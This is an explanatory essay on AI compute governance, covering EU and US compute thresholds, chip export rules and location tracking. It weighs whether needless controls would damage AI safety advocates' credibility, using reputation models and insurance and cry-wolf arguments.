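# Would needless compute controls cost AI safety advocates their credibility?

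## What compute controls are and how they could prove unnecessary

Compute governance uses computing power to monitor or limit the development of artificial intelligence. Computing power here includes chips, the data centres that house them, and the large training runs that produce AI models. The measures used, called compute controls, include devices built into chips, reporting duties and limits on chip exports. Governments have adopted some of them for reasons of trade and military rivalry. AI safety advocates, who press for measures against severe harm from advanced AI, have a different reason. They fear that developers may build systems nobody can control, and they want governments to be able to notice and intervene in time.

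If that danger never appears, the controls could look like a costly mistake, and audiences might give less weight to the next warning from the advocates who asked for them. How much credibility the advocates would lose depends partly on which controls governments adopt and partly on the sense in which those controls prove unnecessary.

### Why chips

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power. Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it almost for free, and governments have struggled to restrict it afterward. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and a chip that one user is occupying is unavailable to others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for governing AI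 through hardware on this difference. The paper, whose nineteen authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities and institutes, lists four properties that make hardware a practical means of governing AI.

Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of early 2024, needed more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can refuse to sell them or cut off a customer who rents them. Few firms make them. In 2023 TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the fabrication of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines used in chipmaking.

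Finally, computing power can be counted. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Real runs need more because their chips don't sustain the rated speed. A run this large has to be deliberate and needs a large facility.

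Compute controls rely on an indirect link between computing power and danger. Models have tended to grow more capable as developers used more compute to build them, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Compute is also only partly visible to regulators. A satellite image may show a data centre, but regulators need the operator's cooperation to learn whether the machines inside are training an AI model or forecasting the weather.

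### The main controls in December 2026

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The Act treats a general-purpose model above that threshold as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The threshold was still 10^25 in April 2026, according to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The Act lets the Commission change the number but gives no formula for doing so, and some researchers already want it raised to 10^26.

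Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was the main American test of reporting rules for large training runs. It required companies to tell the government about planned or ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the higher threshold, which the drafters had intended for future systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

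Customer checks place duties on firms that rent out computing power and on their suppliers. The US Commerce Department released such a rule on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is the full output of about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised that renting out computing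 power fell outside the export rules. The rule was due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November, with public comments to follow.

Limits on chip exports are older. The United States barred sales of leading AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022 and revised the limits a year later. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operated, before the November rule added five more countries. The rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced. Enforcement of the older limits has wavered as well. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved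 Chinese buyers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though none had shipped.

Devices built into chips are the least developed of the tools. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). One way to track a chip is to send it a coded challenge from a server at a known location and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the challenge being sent must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. An industry group that included Nvidia had called tracking untested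 and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud customers abroad to run its location software.

The American rules on this list that were still in force in December 2026 were export rules, meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals. The federal rule closest to what safety advocates had wanted, the reporting duty, lasted about fifteen months. If the chip limits come to look like a blunder, national-security officials will be at least as responsible as the advocates. Whatever their purpose, compute controls can reduce trade and growth, expose private and commercial information, and concentrate power among those who run them.

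### Why advocates treat the controls as insurance

Nobody yet knows how hard alignment, making an AI system reliably do what its makers or users intend, will be. Ordinary engineering may be enough, or developers may need more time than competition allows them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes about this in a personal capacity, argues that governments and companies should be "building the brakes" so that they can slow down if stronger evidence of danger arrives. He thinks the problem "might well be" hard, and he expects that a large coalition of countries could use compute controls to hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He also concedes that such efforts could concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage or provoke a backlash with no gain in safety.

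The argument for starting before the evidence is in rests on how long the hardware would take to develop and deploy. On-chip metering, for example, would use circuits that count the operations a chip performs and could stop it at a set limit. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and that four more years would pass before enough of the world's chips carried it. A government that waited for proof before ordering the work would then need another five and a half to eight years to get meters into enough chips. Ansari adds that the opportunity may pass, because these devices depend on a few firms making nearly all the advanced chips, and that concentration may not last.

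The delay is a stronger reason to start early on some tools than on others. A reporting duty needs a legal text and an office to receive the reports, so a government could set one up fairly late. Only the hardware requires governments to start years ahead, when they don't yet know whether they will need it.

### Five ways a control could prove unnecessary

Alignment may prove easy. Developers would train larger and larger systems, the systems would do what people want, and the reporting duties and tracking devices would have nothing to prevent. An advocate who had said catastrophe was almost certain would clearly have misjudged the risk. The outcome would count far less against someone in Carlsmith's position, who said there was a serious possibility that alignment would be hard and asked for the means to respond to it.

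A second possibility is that the danger is real but arrives much later than feared. The advocates would then have misjudged the timing, but how badly would depend on the control they had called for. If severe danger came eight years after they first called for on-chip metering, that call would have been about on time, but it would be harder to defend eight years of reporting by companies whose models posed no such risk. Acting early can also do harm. Sastry and colleagues record the worry that the United States imposed its chip limits too soon and so pushed China to develop its own chip industry, which would leave the limits weaker by the time they mattered. Others reply that China had begun doing so long before 2022.

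Training compute may also stop being a good measure of danger, in which case the controls would target the wrong thing. The main cause is algorithmic efficiency, as developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer needs 2^(−*t*/8) of the original compute after *t* months. An ability that once took a training run of 10^26 FLOP would fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 27 months, or after 17 to 47 months across the confidence interval.

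More efficient training is only part of the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after training can help a model as much as using five to twenty times the original training compute, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of that original compute. Ansari lists other ways to stay under a threshold, including transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one and shifting computation from training to use. Some specialised models, such as those for biology, may be dangerous even though they use too little compute for any general threshold to cover them.

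A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used to train frontier models had been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models comes to cover many, including some that experience has shown to be harmless. Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower thresholds over time and to raise them, and they would use them only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study.

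If the controls failed in this way, the advocates' mistake would have been using compute to measure the risk, not worrying about it. "Unnecessary" would be an odd description, since a model the rules did not cover could still cause the harm. Sastry and colleagues and Heim and Koessler published these weaknesses alongside their proposals, so nobody could fairly accuse them of overlooking the problem. An advocate who had told the public that 10^25 FLOP separates safe AI from dangerous AI would not have that defence.

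Other safeguards might have been enough. Tests of finished models might have caught the dangerous ones before release, as the UK's AI Security Institute tries to do by agreement with developers, or alignment research might have solved the problem in time. The advocates would then have judged the danger correctly but asked for more protection than it required. That is a milder fault, and it is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the controls. Some of the extra protection is also deliberate. Carlsmith wants serious work on both technical safety and restraint because he does not know which will succeed. If one does, the other may look unnecessary without having been a bad bet. Heim and Koessler accept precautions triggered by a compute threshold on condition that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

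The remaining possibility is that the controls worked but nobody can see that they did. This is the preparedness paradox, in which a precaution that prevents a disaster looks needless because no disaster came. The advocates' judgement was sound, yet from outside the result could look exactly like a world in which alignment was easy. The comparison with insurance fails here because a fire policy does nothing to prevent a fire. A year without a fire is therefore some evidence about the risk, whereas a year without an AI disaster under compute controls could mean either that there was little danger or that the controls worked. Some controls would leave better evidence than others. If companies had to file reports, a later investigator might find a record of a failed safety test and a training run that the company then called off. A refused chip licence leaves no comparable trace, because the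 model it prevented was never built.

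## The case that needless controls would spend the field's credibility

In 2023 prominent AI scientists and company heads signed public warnings about human extinction, and political leaders in several countries promised to look into the matter. Some researchers who shared the concern thought this success had come too early. They argued that if AI that could threaten human survival was still decades away, its opponents might use up the public's patience long before they needed it.

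### A warning that comes too soon

Their scenario assumes that such AI is more than ten years off, perhaps twenty or thirty. In 2023, scientists lend their names to the warnings and politicians stake some of their standing on them. By 2028, what they warned of has not happened. AI has brought many of the promised benefits, along with the ordinary harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, that other critics had been pointing to. The 2023 warnings look silly, and people compare them to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned of exhausted resources and ruinous pollution. But in this scenario the danger is real and only now becoming acute, so leaders need to act together while they still clearly remember looking foolish.

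The advocates in this story were wrong only about the date, and some of them were right about that too. News coverage in 2023 conveyed great urgency even when the person quoted had said the timing was uncertain. A compute control adopted that year would add financial costs to the embarrassment.

The researchers who raised the worry did not conclude that the warnings had been a mistake. They thought alignment and regulation might need decades of preparation, and that early support might prove essential. They wanted advocates to say openly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive and that it could well be more than ten years away. They also wanted advocates to quarrel less with AI ethics researchers, who would probably look right in five years' time and whose proposals for outside testing, licensing and liability overlapped with the advocates' own.

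This happened on a small scale in 2025. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, describes the reception of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had likened the model to a PhD-level expert in every subject. It set new records on benchmarks, but bugs and the abrupt withdrawal of older models marred the launch, and many users thought it was a step backward. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, declared the safety advocates' story refuted, so the advocates took some of the blame for Altman's boast.

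Twenty people who study or advocate AI safety spoke to Obsolete's author afterwards. Most of those he asked about timelines had moved their estimates slightly later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next thirty years, many people should be working on it now. That is a good reason to keep working on the problem, but it may not help an advocate's credibility much with a listener who remembers hearing a much earlier date and may see the thirty years as a retreat.

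The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and he thinks that even ten or twenty years would not be long. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he criticizes the advocates who said AGI was almost here. He argues that they gave the AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. Governments then wanted the technology so badly, he says, that they put unreliable systems to military use. He also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. Marcus quotes Casey Mock, another critic of the advocates, who says their forecasts have almost always been wrong because they expect politicians to respond sensibly to careful argument.

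Marcus doesn't try to separate the advocates' influence from that of the companies' advertising or the products themselves, and he says only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason for the Pentagon's aggression, so his causal story is a conjecture. The warning about credibility holds even if that conjecture is wrong, provided the audience heard "two or three years", saw the years pass, and did not keep track of who had said what.

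### How one group's error becomes everyone's

Most legislators cannot check an argument about alignment themselves. They can ask whether the people making it have been right before, but they know little about most individuals' records, so they rely on the group's. The economist Jean Tirole (1993) modeled this kind of inference in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* to explain why corruption persists in some societies and why some firms keep a reputation for quality.

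In the model, a buyer meets a seller and chooses between two tasks to give them. One task pays well if the seller is honest and badly if they cheat. The other pays moderately and is less exposed to cheating. Write *H* and *D* for what the ambitious task pays the buyer with an honest and a dishonest seller, and *h* and *d* for the cautious one, with *H* > *h* > *d* > *D*. If the buyer thinks the seller honest with probability *p*, the ambitious task is the better choice when

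*p*(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *D*).

A minister faces much the same choice when deciding whether to adopt an expensive compute control on an advocate's advice or settle for a modest reporting duty, with the advocate's reliability in place of the seller's honesty. With illustrative payoffs of 10, 6, 4 and 0 for *H*, *h*, *d* and *D*, the minister should back the expensive control if the advocate is more likely than not to be reliable.

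The minister's estimate of an advocate's reliability depends partly on how reliable other advocates seem, including some the advocate may never have met. Suppose a share *s* of AI safety advocates are reliable, and the minister has a chance *x* of hearing about an unreliable advocate's past blunders. An advocate about whom the minister has heard nothing bad is then reliable with probability *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *x*)). With *s* at 60% and *x* at 25%, this probability is 67%, and the advocate gets the control. If the minister concludes after a costly false alarm that only 40% of advocates are reliable, the probability drops to 47%, and the advocate no longer gets the control, even though their own record is still clean.

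Better information about individuals would repair some of the damage. If the minister had an even chance of hearing about past blunders, an advocate with a clean record would be back at 57% even after the scandal. Tirole argues more generally that a group's reputation would not matter if everyone could see each member's conduct perfectly. By that reasoning, a false alarm would do least harm to famous scientists, who have long public records, and most to new researchers and small organisations, whom few legislators know except as part of the field.

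Tirole then considers the effects of a single burst of bad behaviour. People with stained records have less to gain from behaving well, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but buyers can't tell them apart from older members and so distrust them too. If that distrust lasts long enough, newcomers gain too little from honesty and cheat as well. New generations suffer for their elders' "original sin" even after the elders have gone. A brief crackdown changes nothing in this example, because the group needs a minimum number of consecutive years without cheating to escape the cycle.

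The article published under the same title, Tirole (1996), also derives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation, so the damage need not be permanent. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, adds random shocks to the model and finds that a group with a good reputation can keep it even when conditions worsen, while better conditions may not help a group whose reputation is already bad.

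Only part of this applies to AI safety. Audiences may well judge strangers by their group. But the downward spiral also requires newcomers to become careless because nobody rewards care, and researchers have other reasons to be careful, including professional pride and the opinion of colleagues who check their work. Cheating in Tirole's model is also misconduct, whereas someone who honestly gives a disaster a one-in-ten chance will usually see no disaster. The loss of credibility would spread as the model describes only if audiences took a warning about a disaster that didn't happen as a sign of bad judgement.

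### Why each group may warn more than suits the field

A shared reputation also gives each group a reason to take risks with it. *Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) compares a shared reputation to a shared fishery, which every user has a reason to overfish. Its example is Washington apples, which buyers know by the state's name and not the grower's. Growers earned more for colour, shape and size than for taste, and the industry came to worry that its best-known variety, the Red Delicious, was getting worse to eat. A grower who sells good-looking but mealy apples keeps all the savings, while other growers bear most of the damage to the state's reputation.

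In their model *N* identical producers share a reputation *R*, which moves toward the average quality *q* that they sell. Price rises with reputation and cost rises with quality. In equilibrium each producer chooses a quality at which

*p*′(*R*) = (1 + *rN*/*v*) *c*′(*q*),

where *p*′ is the extra price that a little more reputation brings, *c*′ is the cost of a little more quality, *r* is the rate at which producers discount the future and *v* is the speed at which buyers learn about quality. The larger the bracket, the higher the return that producers demand before they improve anything, and the lower the quality they settle for.

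Suppose the discount rate is 5% a year and *v* is 0.5, meaning that buyers' opinion closes the gap at a rate of about half the gap per year. The bracket is then 1.1 for a single producer and 3 for twenty. If buyers learn five times more slowly, it is 1.5 for one producer and 11 for twenty. Slow learning is much more damaging in a large group, and audiences learn very slowly about forecasts of AI catastrophe because those forecasts may take a decade or more to fail.

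For advocates, "quality" would be the care that goes into a warning. An organisation that names an early date or a vivid catastrophe may quickly win attention, donations and meetings with legislators. If the date passes without incident, the whole field shares the embarrassment, including groups that had advised against naming a date. So an organisation could warn more loudly than the field as a whole would choose, even if everyone involved is honest.

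Winfree and McCluskey assume that buyers can't trace an apple to its grower, but journalists can trace a signed forecast to its author if they take the trouble. The problem should therefore be milder for signed forecasts than for the general impression that "AI safety people" said something. They recommend minimum quality standards, or an understanding among producers that if one cheats, the others will lower their own quality for a while. The second remedy would be absurd for a movement trying to protect its credibility. Minimum standards are more plausible, and *The Economics of Collective Brands* shows what they could achieve. If a brand can monitor its members perfectly and expel those who don't invest in quality, a shared name strengthens each member's incentive to invest, and more so as the brand grows. But AI safety has no membership list, and nobody can expel a careless forecaster.

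### Why a control may leave a deeper mark than a forecast

Most people who hear a failed forecast lose nothing by it, but a control that proves needless hurts chip firms, which lose sales, and their foreign customers, who go without chips. Both groups know what they lost and can talk about it for years, and they have reason to bring it up whenever someone proposes another control.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, shows how opponents can use one control to argue against the next. NVIDIA attacked the rule as "misguided" in a public statement. In September 2025, the company brought it up again while fighting a bill that would have made it offer its AI chips to American buyers first. *'Doomer science fiction'* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said the Diffusion Rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" and that nobody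 should revive it.

The White House had given other reasons for the rule. In the official announcement, which The FPS Review reproduces, it said the rule was meant to strengthen American security and the American economy, thwart chip smuggling and raise security standards. The rule placed no restrictions on sales to 18 close allies. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* describes the company as having "weaponized" the doomer label in its campaign against new chip limits, although Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who introduced them, defended them as an "America First amendment" that would keep chips from the country's enemies. AI safety advocates can evidently be blamed for controls that officials adopted for their own reasons.

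Some American allies, as well as chip firms, have a grievance. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that NATO allies such as Poland and the Baltic states would feel bitterly slighted by their place in the scheme. Any later attempt to restrain dangerous AI through chips would need those allies' cooperation. The paper also noted that American export controls had grown by many hundreds of pages in thirty months.

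None of this proves that the Diffusion Rule damaged anyone's credibility. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake and so had reason to oppose the next bill anyway, and the fact that opponents used the rule as an insult doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. The episode does show that opponents will use a discarded control against a later bill even when the control never took effect. A control that had cost companies money for ten years would give them a much stronger argument.

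Politicians make the problem worse because a minister who pushes a control through against industry's objections uses up favours and party goodwill that are hard to replace. If the control comes to look needless, the minister looks gullible, and colleagues will want stronger evidence before they take the same risk. But politicians dislike admitting mistakes and may defend a useless control for years, which would delay the damage to advocates' credibility but make it worse.

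### The charge that the loss would be deserved

Some sceptics think that advocates who turn out to be wrong deserve to lose credibility. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the warnings about AI at the end of a long list of alarms. Between the world wars, British leaders said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in this world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee saw each war leading to a more intense one. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War ended with almost no shots fired. Mueller says the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and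 terrorism, and now have only AI left to warn about.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the age of famine had begun. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron and his co-author recall the fear in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment. They are more cautious, allowing that this time may be different, but they would bet against it.

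Mueller's sharpest complaint is about how today's warnings are worded. Morgenthau didn't hedge his, and his credibility suffered as the years went by. People who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade have been more "cagey", because if everyone is still alive in ten years, they can say they were 90% right. Hedging would protect a careful advocate such as Joe Carlsmith, who says only that alignment might well be hard, but Mueller sees it as a way to avoid losing credibility when a warning proves wrong.

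*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium, describes how whole movements escape blame for failed predictions of disaster. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two. They state their assumptions, so they can't be blamed when the disaster fails to appear, but activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats, and the experts are generally happy to lend their authority to the popular version. Landau-Taylor's recent example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025. Its authors had to explain that 2027 was only their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. The scenario had included this in a footnote from the start, but its title mentioned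 only 2027.

Both essays rely on an argument about incentives that Tirole's model supports. He notes that members of a group would have no reason to protect its reputation if nobody could observe how they had behaved in the past. A forecaster who gains attention from an alarm and loses nothing when it proves false has little selfish reason to be accurate. On this view, anyone who wants warnings about AI to be worth hearing should want forecasters to lose credibility for false ones.

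Neither Mueller nor Landau-Taylor expects a failed forecast to do much damage to credibility. Mueller thinks that if humanity is still here in ten years, few people will notice that the forecast failed. Landau-Taylor expects most people to lose interest in a predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, without anyone admitting that it isn't coming. Researchers inside the field fear a crushing loss of trust, while these critics complain that there will hardly be one. Experiments on false alarms bear on how large the loss would be. But both sides could be right about who suffers it. Careful wording may protect the expert who made the forecast, while colleagues known only as members of the group lose trust. That would be the worst outcome for everyone, because it would punish the field without giving any individual a reason to be more careful.

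Mueller is right that one quiet decade can't refute a 10% forecast of catastrophe. It is only weak evidence for a much lower forecast over that one. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% gave the quiet decade a 90% chance, and someone who put it at 1% gave it 99%, so the quiet decade shifts the odds between them by a factor of only about 0.9. It counts far more against a forecaster who said 90%, because that forecast made a quiet decade about a tenth as likely as the 1% forecast did. A fair penalty would therefore be much larger for forecasters who were sure of catastrophe than for those who weren't. To judge the less certain forecasters, critics would have to look at their other predictions, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a given year, which can be checked sooner and more often.

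Some of the alarms counted as failures may also have been wrong as forecasts because people acted on them, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Landau-Taylor lists the pollution crisis among the apocalypses that never came, but also explains that most wealthy countries ordered industry to clean up in the 1970s and that substitutes replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Opponents of AI regulation find this defence too convenient. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a partisan polemic, objects that if the feared harm doesn't arrive, alarmists will claim to have caught it just in time. They might well make that claim, and in some cases it would be true.

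### Survivors do the counting

Defenders of the AI warnings also object that the record of past forecasts could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it. Whether the true risk in past decades was tiny or large, anyone alive to count will find that every such forecast has failed. An unbroken run of failures therefore doesn't prove that the next forecast will fail too.

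This point is sound, but it applies to only a small part of the list. Most of the alarms that Mueller and Landau-Taylor collect were about disasters that would have left many witnesses. If mass famine had come in the 1970s, as the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb*, billions of people would have survived to confirm it. The same is true of exhausted metals, drowned coastal cities and even the end of European civilisation. Since people would have seen these forecasts come true, their failure is some evidence that clever people overestimate technological disasters. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the reasoning is similar. Landau-Taylor himself says that we need to judge each prediction on its own merits.

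### Whether visible progress protects the advocates

People who share the author's concern also objected to the 2028 scenario. They replied that if the most powerful AI is twenty or thirty years away, AI will still be doing impressive things in the meantime, and everyone will expect more. People in the early 2030s would then have little reason to think that those who worried in 2023 had been crying wolf. Even if research stalled, personal assistants, AI companions and automated office work would change ordinary life enough to keep AI from dropping out of the news, as nanotechnology did after causing similar excitement. The author accepted this as a strong counter-argument.

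Others in the same discussion were not reassured. Impressive progress mostly means that people benefit from AI, and a technology that helps people every day and has killed hardly anyone will seem safe. Safety advocates would then seem to have tried to slow down something wonderful. The public might still turn against AI companies, but over ordinary harms such as job losses and misinformation. Laws written in response could restrict what companies sell while leaving them free to build more dangerous systems in the laboratory.

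The reception of GPT-5 gives the pessimists some support. The model beat earlier ones on benchmarks, but people still used its release to argue that the warnings had been false, because they compared it with what they had been led to expect. Progress protects the advocates' credibility only if it keeps up with public expectations, which the advocates only partly control.

Compute controls would make the comparison even harder. If AI kept improving quickly under the controls, critics would find it harder to claim that they had stifled it, and the harm from a needless precaution would look smaller. If progress slowed, the same critics could blame the controls for every product that never appeared, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

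## The argument that insurance must be judged by the odds when it was bought

A householder who buys fire insurance and never has a fire loses the premiums, but the policy was still worth buying if the risk of fire justified its price. The householder had to choose before knowing whether the house would burn. Many AI safety advocates defend compute controls in the same way. If governments had good reason to fear losing control of AI when they adopted the controls, then the controls were reasonable, even if no disaster followed in the next decade. Critics who condemned them on the result alone would be showing outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people could have known beforehand.

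Meteorologists have a formal version of this argument, which Roulston and Smith (2004) apply to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they answer the boy's cry, so a response costs *C* = $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of *L* = $600. If the boy thinks there is a probability *p* of a wolf, staying silent costs the village *pL* on average, while calling the villagers costs *C* whether or not a wolf is there. He should therefore cry wolf whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, which here is 10%. Even if his estimates are accurate, as many as 90% of his warnings could then be false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

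Katja Grace, in *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, argues that if an attack is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip up the hill, it is worth putting up with 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She complains that people assume anyone gets only one chance to raise an alarm, and that the first warning must therefore be about an undeniable wolf. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Woods (2022) has the boy tell the villagers his odds. When they find no wolf, they decide that his probabilities were wrong. On the third day none of them comes, and the wolf eats them all.

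### Asking for a rule without predicting a disaster

Defenders of AI safety advocates argue that someone can want to regulate models above some amount of training compute while thinking that disaster is unlikely. Critics often treat the call for regulation as a prediction that those models will be catastrophic without it. The defenders point to the best-known warnings of 2023, which were the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time. None of them gave a date for a catastrophe or said that existing models posed an immediate danger, and the one-sentence statement didn't propose a policy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that year that AI smarter than people would arrive within five to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong until 2043.

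A parable about a drug shows why the distinction matters for compute thresholds. A patient wants to try an untested drug, and a friend warns that even 100 mg may be unsafe. The patient takes 100 mg and is fine. The friend warns against a higher dose, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg without harm. The patient decides the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The friend had warned only that nobody knew which dose might kill. Likewise, if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is harmless, that doesn't show what a model trained with a hundred times as much compute would do.

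Anyone who campaigns for an expensive control is still claiming, even if they never say so, that the danger is likely enough to justify the expense. Roulston and Smith make a similar point about weather warnings, that a forecaster who simply says "storm" has already assumed something about what listeners stand to lose. Critics can fairly ask advocates what minimum probability would have justified the control and whether the evidence supported it. Some early proposals would do badly on that test because they set thresholds below the compute used for models already in public use.

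The defence also applies only to people who stated the odds honestly. A commenter in the online discussion *Should we cry "wolf"?* argues that the villagers may be justified in trusting someone less once they realise that person wasn't trying to describe reality. A householder who exaggerates the risk of fire to persuade the neighbours to share the premium can't complain if they later feel cheated.

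Stuart Russell answers the complaint that nothing has happened yet by imagining an asteroid on course to hit the Earth decades from now. Nobody would suggest waiting until the year before impact to start thinking about it. This is a good reply to people who think a distant danger needs no preparation. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and check each other's work, whereas researchers disagree about whether the AI danger is coming at all.

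Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expected critics to declare the scenario discredited. After the two White House advisers dismissed the advocates' warnings in 2025, he called the advisers' posts "deranged and/or dishonest", according to Obsolete. In January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he and his co-authors moved their forecast for AI that can write code on its own from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as their new horizon for superintelligence. A missed date does not by itself refute the case for precautions, but listeners may reasonably treat the revision as some evidence of how well the group forecasts.

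One advocate, who puts the chance of doom from AGI at about 90%, expects people to accuse him of crying wolf if humanity survives. He replies that one-in-ten outcomes aren't uncommon and says he will accept the damage to his reputation. But the insurance argument does little to defend a 90% forecast, and other advocates' reputations might suffer too.

### Where the comparison with insurance weakens

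Householders pay their own insurance premiums, but the burden of compute controls would fall largely on chip firms, their customers and anyone waiting for the benefits of AI, often without their agreement. A reader of Grace's essay explains how this could end badly. The shepherd may think a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip, while his neighbours, who own fewer of the sheep, think it is only ten times worse. He may still find it worthwhile to risk a twentieth false alarm, but they don't find it worthwhile to answer, and nobody comes for the twenty-first. The neighbours haven't misjudged the probability of an attack, and they are right to stop coming because they have less at stake.

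Fire insurance does offer an argument for making other people contribute. In the 1700s, Philadelphia's wooden houses stood close together, and careless owners didn't bear all the losses when a fire spread. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual there in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbors, so owners spend too little on fire resistance unless they are made to spend more. An AI company is in a similar position because most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the company. That may justify making the company pay for precautions. But people who have to pay for a precaution they didn't choose can demand better evidence than a householder needs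 before buying a policy.

Part of the premium would be delayed benefits. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending partly on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticises advocates who talk as if restraint would be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how quickly the extra time would make AI safer. His estimate is for a real slowdown, whereas a duty to report large training runs would cause very little delay, so its premium would be much smaller.

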